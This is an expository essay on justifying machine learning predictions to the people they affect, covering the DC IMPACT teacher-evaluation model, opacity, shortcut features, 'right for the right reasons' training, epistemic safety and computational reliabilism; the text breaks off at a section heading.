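# Justifying Machine Learning Predictions to the People They Affect

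## Predictions, explanations and the people they affect

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program by fitting it to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks, employers, hospitals, welfare agencies and courts use such programs, called *models*, to estimate something about a person, such as how likely she is to repay a loan, and then act on the estimate. A model's output about a case is a *prediction*. What a person or institution does with it is a *decision*, and the person the decision is about is the *decision subject*. Often nobody can say why a model predicted what it did. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters and about what institutions owe decision subjects.

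### The IMPACT case

In 2009 the public schools of Washington, D.C., began rating their teachers with a system called IMPACT. Reading and mathematics teachers in grades 4 to 8, fewer than one in five teachers, got half their rating from a statistical model that the research firm Mathematica had developed. The rest, according to Education Next, came from classroom observation (35 percent), the principal's view of the teacher's contribution to the school (10 percent) and a score for the school as a whole (5 percent). Teachers could receive a bonus for a high rating or be dismissed for a low one.

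Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, spent months asking a district official how the scores were calculated, and the official told her to wait for a technical report. Bax asked how the district could defend judging people "by a measure for which you are unable to provide" an explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh takes up her question in *The Right to Explanation* and argues that institutions owe people explanations.

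The model is simpler than that exchange suggests. Isenberg and Hock (2012), in *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year*, set out how it worked. It first predicted the test score that each pupil would have reached with the average Washington teacher, using the pupil's scores from the year before, poverty status, command of English, special education status and attendance. A teacher's "value added" was then, roughly, an average over her pupils:

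value added = average of (actual score − predicted score)

If classes with a given background typically finish 5 points above the city average, a teacher whose class does the same counts as average, and one whose class finishes lower counts as below average. The model also weighted each pupil by time spent with the teacher, corrected for luck in the earlier test, and moved the scores of teachers with few pupils towards the average. Teachers with fewer than 15 pupils got no score. The core of the model is multiple regression, a standard tool of social science, while the correction for luck and the adjustment for few pupils are separate statistical techniques. Isenberg and Hock publish the regression coefficients for each subject.

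Vredenburgh describes the model as complex and proprietary. One of its builders, who has an interest in defending it, says in Mathematica's *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD* ("WMD" is a critic's label for harmful models) that five public technical reports document it, and that the district later cut its weight to 35 percent. The dates explain some of the disagreement. The first report, Isenberg and Hock's *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added for IMPACT and TEAM in DC* (2010), came out on August 20, 2010, after the first year of scoring had ended. A critic of the dismissals, writing in The Hechinger Report's *Were Some D.C. Teacher Dismissals Based on Flawed Calculations*, could find only a guidebook on the district's website. Even a published report that a statistician can follow may not help a teacher understand why her own score is low.

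Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, had reason to want that second kind of answer. Education Week (2012) recounts that she had excellent observation ratings, received a low value-added score and lost her job. More than half her pupils had come from another elementary school, and there was concern that some Washington pupils were arriving in their new classes with falsely high scores. An inflated earlier score makes the model predict too high a later one, so the next teacher appears to have taught badly. Even a correctly calculated score may therefore fail to measure her teaching. The district also acknowledged errors in the 2012–13 ratings that affected 44 teachers, one of whom it had wrongly dismissed, according to *The value-add of value-add*, a post by the teaching policy group NCTQ.

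Teacher evaluation is still being debated in Washington, D.C. In an undated letter, *Block Chair Mendelson's IMPACT Task Force*, the Washington Teachers' Union demands a vote by its members on their evaluation system. A working group on the subject is due to meet on December 14, 2026, according to DC Day Night's *Notice of Meeting of DCPS Educator Evaluation and Performance Working Group* (2026).

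### How a model learns, and why its outputs can resist explanation

Many models in use today are far harder to follow than a regression. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank has records of the income, age, debts, missed payments and home address of 200,000 earlier borrowers, and of whether each one repaid. These records are labelled examples, meaning inputs paired with the right answer. In *supervised learning*, the developers choose a general form of model with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded answers. Training changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss. In symbols, the goal is to find the parameters θ that minimize the sum of L(f_θ(x), y) over all the borrowers, where x is a borrower's data, y is whether that borrower repaid, f_θ is the model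 and L is the loss. The trained model estimates from the applicant's data that she has a 22 percent chance of defaulting. The bank refuses everyone above 15 percent, so it sends her a letter of refusal.

In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) divides a similar case, the rejection of a job candidate, into five stages: the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the representation of the candidate as a set of measured features, and the output. The candidate can fairly ask "Why me?" at each stage. The loan applicant might have fared differently if the data had included different past borrowers, or if the bank had recorded her rent payments. Kasirzadeh observes that most explanation methods deal only with the learned function and the features behind a particular output.

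A model can score well on its training examples by effectively memorising them. Developers therefore hold back some of the records, perhaps a fifth, from training and test the finished model on them. Performance on this held-out data is the usual evidence that a model is reliable, but it is weaker evidence about cases unlike those in the records. A model may have learned a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts well in the training and test data but is not what the task is about, and so can fail elsewhere. It may also rely on a *proxy*, a measured variable that stands in for something not measured directly, as a home address can stand in for wealth or ethnicity. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot check the model's predictions about them.

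Somebody must also decide which errors matter most, because test data cannot settle that. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that developers always trade one kind of mistake against another. The bank must weigh turning away people who would have repaid against lending to people who will not.

A *deep network* is a model made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The unit's output becomes an input to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights. In a plain regression, an extra thousand pounds of income shifts every applicant's score by the same amount, whereas in a deep network the shift can depend on everything else in the application.

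Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces the difficulty to the way developers work. They choose the architecture and the learning algorithm, but training sets the weights, which interact in ways that make it almost impossible to follow an input through to an output. Even when nothing is hidden, a full list of the weights may be little help, because the abstract properties a network learns to represent often do not map neatly onto individual parameters.

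An *opaque model* is one whose outputs people cannot explain, because it is too complex or its owner keeps its workings secret. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from input to output. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, adds that a system is opaque only to people who do not know the elements of it that matter for explaining what it does. IMPACT's model, for example, was opaque to Bax but transparent to its builders.

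*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the whole algorithm that turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and machine used. Publishing the IMPACT formulas gave functional transparency to those able to read them, but Wysocki's complaint concerned a single run and the data that went into it.

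When a model is opaque, developers often use a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME and Shapley values, two widely used methods, give each input a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. The concern with any such explanation is its *faithfulness*, or how accurately it describes what the output depended on.

### What there is to justify

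When the loan applicant asks the bank to justify itself, she may mean its belief that she is likely to default, its refusal of the loan, its practice of running every application through this model, or the explanation in its letter. Justifying one of these does not necessarily justify the others. The bank might assess her risk correctly but still be wrong to refuse her if its threshold is needlessly strict. It might also have good reasons to refuse her but give the wrong reasons in its letter.

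With IMPACT, it is easy to confuse reasons for having the system with reasons for trusting an individual score. The University of Virginia's Batten School reports research by James Wyckoff, Thomas Dee and Jessalynn James, who found that IMPACT's incentives continued to encourage some low-performing teachers to leave. That finding is a reason for having the system, but it gives no reason to think that Wysocki's score was right. Her case alone also doesn't show that the schools would do better without IMPACT.

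*Epistemic justification* gives grounds for believing an output is true, and *moral justification* gives grounds for holding that acting on it is permissible or fair. A bank may have excellent evidence that people on a certain street default more often, and it may still be unfair to penalise a careful payer for her neighbours' record. Both kinds of justification matter wherever an institution sets a cutoff. Isenberg and Hock warn that teachers with similar value-added scores may be statistically indistinguishable. Whether a district may still keep one and dismiss the other is a moral question, though the statistics are relevant to it.

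Reasons divide in a similar way. A *motivating reason* is the consideration an agent acted on. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it. Suppose a loan officer rejects an applicant because he dislikes her accent, ignoring that her debts are far beyond her means. The accent is his motivating reason, and the debts are a normative reason. If the debts make refusal the correct decision, they are also a *correct-making feature* of the case, and he reached the right decision for the wrong reason. A cause need not be a reason of either kind. In Vredenburgh's example, illness explains why someone failed to pick up a friend from the airport, although she did not act on it as a reason.

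McDermid and colleagues argue that explanation methods describe how a prediction came about but do not supply good reasons for it. A method may show that missed payments weighed heavily in an applicant's score. The model gives them that weight because doing so produced accurate results in training. If she asks why that should count against her, the people who chose the data and the target have to answer.

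### Who needs a justification, and for what

The applicant is one kind of stakeholder among several, and the others want different things from the bank.

| Stakeholder | In the loan case | What they need a justification for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | The applicant | The refusal, in terms she can check, dispute or act on |
| Decision-maker | The bank employee who approves or refuses | Relying on this prediction about this applicant |
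| Developer | The team that built the model | Expecting it to work on new applicants |
| Regulator or court | A financial supervisor, a judge | The model's use under the law, or liability for a particular harm |
| Data subject | Earlier borrowers | The use of their records |
| Public | Everyone who may need credit | Letting banks decide in this way at all |

The applicant needs *contestability*, the ability to demand that the bank revoke a past decision, and *recourse*, the ability to act to get a better decision in future. To contest a decision, she must be able to find an error or unfairness in it. For recourse, she must know what to change. If her age counted against her, an accurate explanation of the refusal might let her contest it but give her no recourse, because she cannot change her age.

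A person's role is only a rough guide to what they need from an explanation. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical model. Physicians have to reconcile its output with their own clinical expectations and defend their recommendations to patients. Patients need some confidence that the advice is valid, and may have to explain their choice to their families. Many schemes class both groups as "end users", but one explanation is unlikely to serve them equally well. The paper also notes that many organisations say they want to give users insight into their models, but in practice only the organisations' own developers use the tools.

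Much of this debate uses the word "trust". To *rely* on something is to act on the supposition that it will work, as people do with a bridge. To *trust* someone, in the fuller sense that many philosophers give the word, is also to expect them to take one's dependence on them seriously. *Trustworthiness* means deserving trust. People can trust a model or a bank that does not deserve it, or leave one that does unused.

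### Five positions

Philosophers have given five main answers to Bax's question. Some draw on *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and argue that a proven record of accuracy is enough to justify relying on a model nobody can explain. Vredenburgh and others reply that powerful institutions owe explanations to the people they have power over, however accurate the model is. Sceptics deny that there is a general right to explanations, and look to other safeguards for the interests such a right is meant to protect. Others argue that an institution must justify its decision by pointing to the facts that make it correct, but need not justify the model's inner workings. The most restrictive view is that institutions should avoid opaque models for consequential decisions, or keep them to limited roles.

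## What it means for a prediction to be made for the right reasons

A loan officer who rejects an unqualified applicant because of her accent makes the right decision for the wrong reason. People say that models do this too, but a model has no dislikes, so it is not obvious what they mean. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) retells a story that illustrates the general idea. A father stands with his young son on a motorway bridge and calls out whenever a sports car passes. After ten minutes the boy says it's easy and points to an old red Volkswagen Beetle, explaining that all sports cars are red. His rule fitted the examples his father gave him, but Ross writes that a model that has learned such a rule will be wrong once conditions change.

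The phrase "for the right reasons" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean that an output depends only on inputs that ought to matter, that it depends on the features of the case that make the output correct, or that it would still have been right if things had been slightly different. A model can satisfy one of these and fail another, so a regulator's demand for "the right reasons" is ambiguous unless it specifies which meaning applies.

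### Two hospitals

An invented example helps distinguish the readings. Half the patients who have a chest scan at hospital A are sick. Staff wheel a portable scanner to patients too ill to walk, and the machine leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. The mark appears on 95 percent of sick patients' scans and 5 percent of healthy patients' scans. One model uses only the mark and predicts sickness whenever it is present, so it is 95 percent accurate. Another uses only the lungs and correctly classifies 90 percent of each group.

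If the developers test both models on held-out scans from hospital A, the mark model will score higher. Giving a single model both kinds of information doesn't help either. Suppose the two signals err independently. When a scan has the mark but the lungs look healthy, the mark favours sickness by 19 to 1 and the lungs favour health by 9 to 1. Together they give odds of 19 to 9, or about 68 percent, that the patient is sick. When the mark is missing and the lungs look diseased, the same odds favour health. The most accurate rule at hospital A is therefore to predict from the mark alone, and training that rewards only accuracy will tend towards that rule.

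Hospital B uses the portable scanner for everybody, so every scan has the mark. If half of its patients are sick too, the mark model predicts that all of them are sick and is right 50 percent of the time. The lung model is still right 90 percent of the time.

Almost anyone would say that the lung model has the better basis for its predictions, but it is hard to explain why in a way that also gives sensible answers in other cases.

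### Permitted inputs

The simplest answer is that a prediction based on the mark is made for the wrong reasons because the mark was never supposed to matter. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) turns this idea into a way of training models. The paper defines a model as right for the right reasons if its learned rules "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem". This definition is broader than the method, which targets conformity with expert knowledge in the hope that better generalization will follow.

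An expert first fills in an annotation matrix A, with a row for each training example n and a column for each input d. The entry A_nd is 1 if input d should be irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. For the scans from hospital A, the expert would enter 1 for the pixels in the corner where the mark appears. Training then minimizes this loss:

L(θ, X, y, A) = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log(ŷ_nk) + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log(ŷ_nk))² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

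The part before λ₁ is the usual classification loss. Here y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model assigns to class k for that example. The loss is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Ross and colleagues label this part "right answers".

The term beginning with λ₁, labelled "right reasons", is new. The derivative ∂/∂x_nd measures how much the model's log probabilities, summed over the classes, would change if input d changed slightly. Multiplying by A_nd keeps only the inputs that the expert marked as irrelevant, and squaring makes increases and decreases count alike. The penalty therefore grows as the model becomes more sensitive to those inputs. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties.

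Choosing λ₁ is difficult because developers usually pick such numbers by checking accuracy on held-out data, and if those data contain the same misleading pattern, a model that uses it will score higher. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" parts are of roughly equal size.

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network normally reached 96 percent accuracy on test images. They added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. The shade of the square corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network now scored 99.6 percent on the training images and 55 percent on the test images. When they penalised sensitivity to the squares, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

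In another experiment, the researchers built small coloured images that two unrelated rules could sort perfectly, one about the corners and one about the top row. Nothing in the data favoured either rule, but the network learned the corner rule every time they trained it, until they penalised it for relying on the corners. It then learned the top-row rule. When nobody knows which inputs to penalise, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalised for relying on what the earlier ones relied on, and letting an expert choose among them.

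The method depends on someone knowing what to forbid, so at hospital A, someone has to notice the mark first. Ross and colleagues concede that experts may find it hard to fill in the matrix when single inputs, such as pixels, mean little on their own. The derivative also describes only the effect of small changes, so it can be close to zero for a case far from the boundary between two classes, even though a large change to the same input would alter the prediction.

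A list of forbidden inputs can also be too lenient, since forbidden information may come in through permitted channels. A bank that deletes ethnicity from its records and keeps home addresses has not removed much. And it can be too strict, as a toy model in Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, shows. The task is to say whether x is 0 or 1, given x and an irrelevant input y that is also 0 or 1. The model calculates

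z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" whenever z is above 0.5. If x is 0, then z is 0. If x is 1, then z is 1 or 1.3. The model is right in every possible case, yet y enters the calculation, and a penalty on the sensitivity of z to y would count against it. It is hard to see what anyone could complain of here. The irrelevant input changes a number inside the model and never changes the answer.

### Correct-making features and proxies

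Another view is that the lung model's predictions depend on the disease and the mark model's do not. On this view, a prediction is made for the right reasons if it depends on the facts that make the resulting decision correct.

Philosophers who want institutions to justify their decisions rather than the workings of their models object that even very reliable models seldom work this way and mostly use proxies. Their best example is an algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019, which helped a healthcare system allocate resources to patients. It used expected medical costs as a proxy for medical need. The cost estimates were accurate and did not favour either black or white patients. But black patients had, on average, a much heavier burden of disease than white patients with the same expected costs. The algorithm's users saw both groups as equally needy, so anyone who wanted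 to allocate by need gave black patients too little.

These critics also argue that researchers could find out exactly how the algorithm calculated expected cost and still not know whether its allocations were correct. To judge that, they had to decide what the resources were meant to achieve, which examining the model could not tell them. If the right criterion is need, the algorithm was making mistakes about black patients. If it is the benefit a patient can expect from treatment, the critics suggest that expected cost might be a fair proxy, on some assumptions about who uses healthcare.

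The objection succeeds against the strict version of this reading. If a bank is right to refuse a loan, that is roughly because the applicant would not repay it, but the bank can't know this when she applies. It has only evidence, such as her debts and missed payments. Human experts also rely on evidence, as when a doctor takes a shadow on a lung as a sign of disease. If using proxies were enough to make the reasons wrong, nobody would ever predict anything for the right reasons.

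One might therefore loosen the requirement and ask for signs that are connected to the correct-making feature in the right way, but being caused by the disease is not enough to make the connection right. A shadow on the lung seems to qualify, yet the disease also causes the mark at hospital A, because it makes patients too ill to walk and so the staff bring the portable scanner. The mark's link to the disease depends on this habit of the hospital staff, which another hospital may not share and which this one could drop next month. The doctors also learn little from the mark, since the staff had already judged the patient to be very ill. To explain what is wrong with the mark, one has to consider what would happen if the habit were different.

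The cost algorithm has a different problem. Its inputs might all be reasonable, and its predictions of cost might hold up anywhere, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. Testing a model against nearby cases will never reveal such a mistake if the testers measure success by the same wrong target, so the question about correct-making features is still necessary, at least when someone will act on the prediction.

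### Nearby cases

Vandenburgh draws on the theory of knowledge. If a clock has stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to glance at it at 8:14, she has a true belief about the time and a good reason to hold it, but few would say she knows the time. If she had looked a minute later, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong. Many philosophers conclude that knowledge requires *safety*, which means that the belief could not easily have been false. In the standard terms, it must be true in all the nearby possible worlds in which the person still holds it.

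A model meets this condition if the same output would also have been correct in similar situations. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Vandenburgh points out that if 2 percent of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will nearly always be right, even if its outputs have nothing to do with the patients. A similar worry arises in law. Suppose one company runs 80 percent of the buses in a city and an unidentified bus causes a crash. The company is probably responsible, yet most people think a court should not hold it liable on that figure alone. Vandenburgh takes this to show that likelihood alone is not enough to end an inquiry or to act on, and concludes that a model deserves trust only if its users can know that its outputs are correct.

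One tests for safety by keeping the background of a case and changing the thing that matters. In Vandenburgh's example, a model correctly identifies a gull in a picture with water behind it. If the model would also call a warbler a gull against the same water, its correct answer about the gull was unsafe. The mark model fails the same test, because it still predicts sickness when a sick patient's scan is altered to show healthy lungs but keeps the mark. Vandenburgh's formula z passes, though the permitted-inputs reading may rule it out.

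Whether a prediction is safe depends on which cases count as near. Vandenburgh explains that measuring the distance between two images pixel by pixel gives the wrong results. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel would be different, though that is a nearby possibility. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's scan with a copy of a sick patient's, the image would be identical to the sick patient's, though that possibility is remote. Vandenburgh prefers to count a case as near if it is likely enough given the model's output. If a Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid, its reports of Covid can be safe where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct reports are unsafe, because the patient could so easily have had SARS.

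But likelihood alone doesn't give the expected answer about the two hospitals. At hospital A, 5 percent of the mark model's predictions of sickness are false, compared with 10 percent of the lung model's. If nearness depends only on how probable an error is, the mark model is safer as long as it is used only at hospital A. To prefer the lung model there, we have to count a healthy patient with a mark on her scan as a nearby case, even though such patients are rare. There is some reason to do so. A healthy woman with a broken leg may get the portable scanner because she can't walk, and the mark model will then predict that she is sick. Her complaint is that the prediction had nothing to do with her lungs, and that complaint would be just as strong if hospital B did not exist.

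Developers, by contrast, want to know where a model will work, and for them Vandenburgh's emphasis on likelihood is the useful part. A model has to withstand only the changes and tricks that its users can expect to meet, not every conceivable one. Certifying a model as safe in this sense therefore requires examining both the model and the place where people will use it.

### Whether a doctor can know what an opaque model predicts

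Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, use the idea of safety to argue that opacity itself does damage. Their example is a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is reliable and the doctor has evidence that it is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system is opaque, so the doctor cannot tell how it arrived at its output.
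2. AI systems can malfunction.
3. The doctor has no way to check whether this output is correct.
4. The stakes for the patient are high.
5. So, relative to the doctor's own perspective, his belief about her risk could easily be false, despite his evidence that the system works reliably.
6. A person knows something only if, relative to her perspective, her belief could not easily be false. Schmidt and colleagues call their version of this condition Safety*.
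7. So the doctor does not know the patient's risk, even if the system has it right. He was lucky.

The third step is stronger than it may look. A risk is a probability, so one patient's outcome cannot confirm or refute it. If the system reports a 20 percent risk of recurrence and the cancer returns, the report may still have been correct.

The words "relative to his perspective" matter most here. Vandenburgh's account depends on how the model would behave in similar cases, and a model that nobody can interpret might behave well in all of them. On his account, signs that the model uses odd features are only evidence that something may be wrong. For Schmidt and colleagues, the doctor lacks knowledge even if the model is robust, because for all he can tell, it could have failed this time. If Vandenburgh is right, the hospital should test the model under more varied conditions, but if Schmidt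 and colleagues are right, the doctor also needs a way to tell a good output from a bad one.

The role of the stakes in the argument is less clear. How much a patient stands to lose doesn't affect how often the system fails. *Reasons, attenuators, and virtue*, an article by Schmidt listed in the philosophy directory PhilPeople, offers one possible link, which is that practical considerations can weaken a person's reasons for believing something. The same evidence might then be enough for a belief about tomorrow's weather but too little for a belief about cancer. Readers who think the stakes make no difference to how much evidence a belief needs will want to drop the fourth step, which would weaken the argument.

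This argument may prove too much. Doctors act every day on laboratory results that they did not produce and could not reproduce, and it would be strange to say that they never know a patient's blood count. Vandenburgh notes that people understand the computations behind most scientific instruments well, and that a human informant can be held to account for what she says, whereas an opaque model offers neither assurance. These differences answer part of this objection. They also suggest that a hospital could make up for some of a model's opacity with good maintenance, independent checks and a named person who answers for its results, even if nobody understood the model any better. Defenders of computational reliabilism, which applies reliabilism to computer systems, would go further and deny that the opacity had to be made up for at all.

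The critics who raised the problem of proxies have a different reply. Suppose the doctor learns that the system based its output on the patient's postcode and a faint texture in the scan. Unless he knows how those relate to the return of cancer, he is no closer to knowing her risk. The critics say he needs an explanation of why the conclusion is correct, whether or not the first system reached it by the same reasoning. Some of them would have a second AI system provide that explanation.

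This reply seems right about what it takes to confirm a prediction but wrong about what it takes to reject one. Knowing what a model relied on is more useful for detecting a bad basis than for confirming a good one. A doctor at hospital B who learns that a model used only the scanner mark should discard the prediction, and she needs no theory of the disease to do so. If she learns that it used the lungs, she can rule out one kind of failure, but the prediction may still be among the 10 percent that are false.

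### Whether a model has reasons at all

So far, "reasons" has loosely meant whatever an output depends on. A person's motivating reason is something that, from her point of view, counts in favour of the action, and a model has no such point of view. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, think the notion can still be extended to AI systems. On their functional account, a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, and nothing has to be aware of them. Critics have described the proposal as being about what would have been motivating reasons if a person had made the decision on the same considerations, but the account is more modest and doesn't rely on an imagined person.

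A system's motivating reasons can be mistaken, just as a person's can. Baum and colleagues give the example of someone who eats spinach because he wrongly believes it is a good source of iron. A system works well when its motivating reasons match the normative reasons for what it recommends, and when it responds to those reasons across a broad range of situations. This standard comes close to combining the correct-making features reading with the nearby cases reading.

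Baum and colleagues use a hiring example to show why predictions should be explained by reasons rather than by a list of inputs and their weights. Herbert, a personnel manager, ranks an applicant called April among his top three because she has good grades from Yale, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. The company's system leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation. The system may be biased against black women like April. Or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, in which case those strengths together count against hiring her. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or his own judgment. Baum and colleagues admit that a track record can sometimes settle such a conflict, but Herbert's record may be as good as the system's, and a record for picking the best applicant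 is hard to establish.

To resolve the conflict, Herbert has to know what role each fact played. In another version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her daughter. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that the degree no longer counts for much, but he regards a rich and well-connected family as an asset to the firm. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he still can't tell whether the bribe counted against her directly, cancelled a point in her favour, or did both. He couldn't tell from a score that ranks the bribe as the most important input either.

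*Critical Engagement*, a paper on AI in healthcare, makes the related argument that doctors who can assess a model's reasons as they would a colleague's can correct their own judgments and make more accurate decisions. This partly answers critics who call knowledge of proxies useless, since an unfamiliar proxy may lead a doctor to something she had overlooked. Experiments are needed to determine how often proxies help doctors in this way and how often they mislead them.

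A model may contain nothing that corresponds to a reason. Baum and colleagues consider three possibilities: there may be no decision process of the relevant kind, there may be one that people cannot access, or there may be one that people can access but not understand. They reply that explanations of human action also simplify a very complicated process, and that one can build a simpler system which behaves like the original for similar cases and take the reasons from that. Where no reasons exist inside the model, they would interpret its behaviour from the outside. This is hard to reconcile with their own requirement that an explanation give the information that really contributed to the output, without confabulation, because two different sets of "reasons" could fit the same behaviour equally well, as the corner rule and the top-row rule did for Ross and colleagues' coloured images.

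Some in this group are not troubled by that. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. That premise supports the claim that the outputs are sensitive to relevant facts, but less obviously the claim that the system weighs those facts as reasons, because the mark model also worked very well at hospital A.

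Designers can build a system whose reasons are open to inspection. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a simulated agent that must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. A separate reasoning component holds explicit rules, such as one linking "there is a person in the water" to an obligation to rescue them, and an order of priority for when obligations conflict. If the agent ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" identifies the reason it missed, and the agent adds the rule. Anyone can look up which facts the agent treats as reasons and which take precedence. A model trained on loan records or chest scans has no such component. Training adjusts its weights until the outputs fit the records, and people who want to know its reasons have to work them out afterwards.

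## The view that proven reliability is enough

Schmidt and colleagues hold that a doctor who relies on an opaque model doesn't know his patient's risk, because he can't rule out that the model failed this time. Reliabilists think this standard is too strict. They hold that if the model is usually right, the doctor doesn't have to understand how it works or be able to tell its good outputs from its bad ones.

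### Justification without an explanation

The standard form of the theory is *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) explains it with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. An expert bird-watcher and a novice see a bird land on a branch, and both believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right, but the novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified. The expert couldn't describe the mental steps by which she identified the bird, but few people would think less of her belief for that. A network trained on millions of bird photographs is in much the same position, except that its mistakes are easier to count than hers.

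Perception also justifies beliefs in people who can't explain how it works. A woman who sees that a door is closed knows that it is closed, even if she knows nothing about the visual system. If she had to explain how vision works before she could trust it, she would have very few justified beliefs. It would be odd to require such an explanation only for models.

A reliable process can still go wrong, especially in unfamiliar surroundings. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light far more strongly, so dragonflies sometimes land in pools of it and get stuck. Smart and colleagues accept that models are fragile in a similar way and can be called reliable only within a certain domain.

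Under this theory, the bird-watcher's belief is justified whether or not anyone has checked her record. That leaves a practical gap, because a hospital choosing between two models has to find out which is reliable before it uses either.

### Evidence of reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to fill this gap for medicine with *computational reliabilism*, an account that Durán and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations. Durán and Jongsma's example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in trusting the dose it gives if it is reliable, and they describe four kinds of evidence for judging this, called *reliability indicators*. First, developers verify the program by comparing its answers with known solutions, and validate it by comparing them with experimental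 data. Second, they test its robustness, meaning whether its results reflect the problem itself or a quirk of the model. Third, they look at how similar methods have performed. Fourth, medical experts judge whether the system and its results make sense.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation can't replace this evidence. Suppose a hospital uses a second program to map which parts of a scan an opaque model relied on. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that the map is right. If only a third program can check the map, he will need a fourth to check the third, and so on.

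Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, doubts that this regress has to start. Explanation tools are often simple enough to understand, and some correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. For example, a program might find the smallest change to a loan application that would turn a refusal into an approval, and anyone with access to the model can test that change. Buijsman seems right about this, though an explanation still needs evidence of its own accuracy. Durán and Jongsma are less opposed to transparency than their argument suggests. They say their account doesn't require it, but they later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

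### Why a face classifier fails

By "reliable", computational reliabilists mean more than "accurate on test data". Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, treats reliability as a propensity. A reliable algorithm would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases it has not yet been run on, so a good record is only evidence of reliability. Durán sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. *Technical performance* includes data handling, testing and error rates. *Computer-based scientific practice* covers the expertise and accepted theory that go into an algorithm. The *social construction of reliability* covers the debate and replication through which a community comes to accept or reject an algorithm's results.

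Durán's main example of a failure is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán describes this as about 95 percent accuracy, but the measure is actually the chance that the network ranks a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that overfitting did not explain the original result. They then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

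Durán denies that anyone can justifiably believe a man is a criminal on this basis. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any established work on crime. Durán calls such systems "just a bunch of data analysis". On this account, transparency would not have helped either. If Wu and Zhang had shown that the curve of a man's mouth produced his score, they would have explained the score without giving any reason to believe it.

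Accuracy on a balanced set of photographs is weak evidence of how reliable the network would be in a city, where few people are criminals. Suppose it classified 95 percent of each group correctly on new faces, and police used it in a city where 1 percent of people were criminals. Out of 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so about five in six of the people it flagged would be innocent.

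But if the network went on sorting strangers correctly for years, plain process reliabilism would seem to imply that its scores justify belief. Durán also requires a link to accepted knowledge, which comes close to requiring that the model predict for the right reasons. However, he allows this link to be made after the prediction. If an algorithm that merely finds patterns suggests a drug, researchers can be justified in believing the suggestion once it fits what they know of the disease and clinical trials have confirmed it.

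Durán's critics can also use the example to defend explanation methods. An explanation showing that the score depended on the shape of the mouth would give a judge an excellent reason to ignore the score. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of these methods could argue this way.

### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

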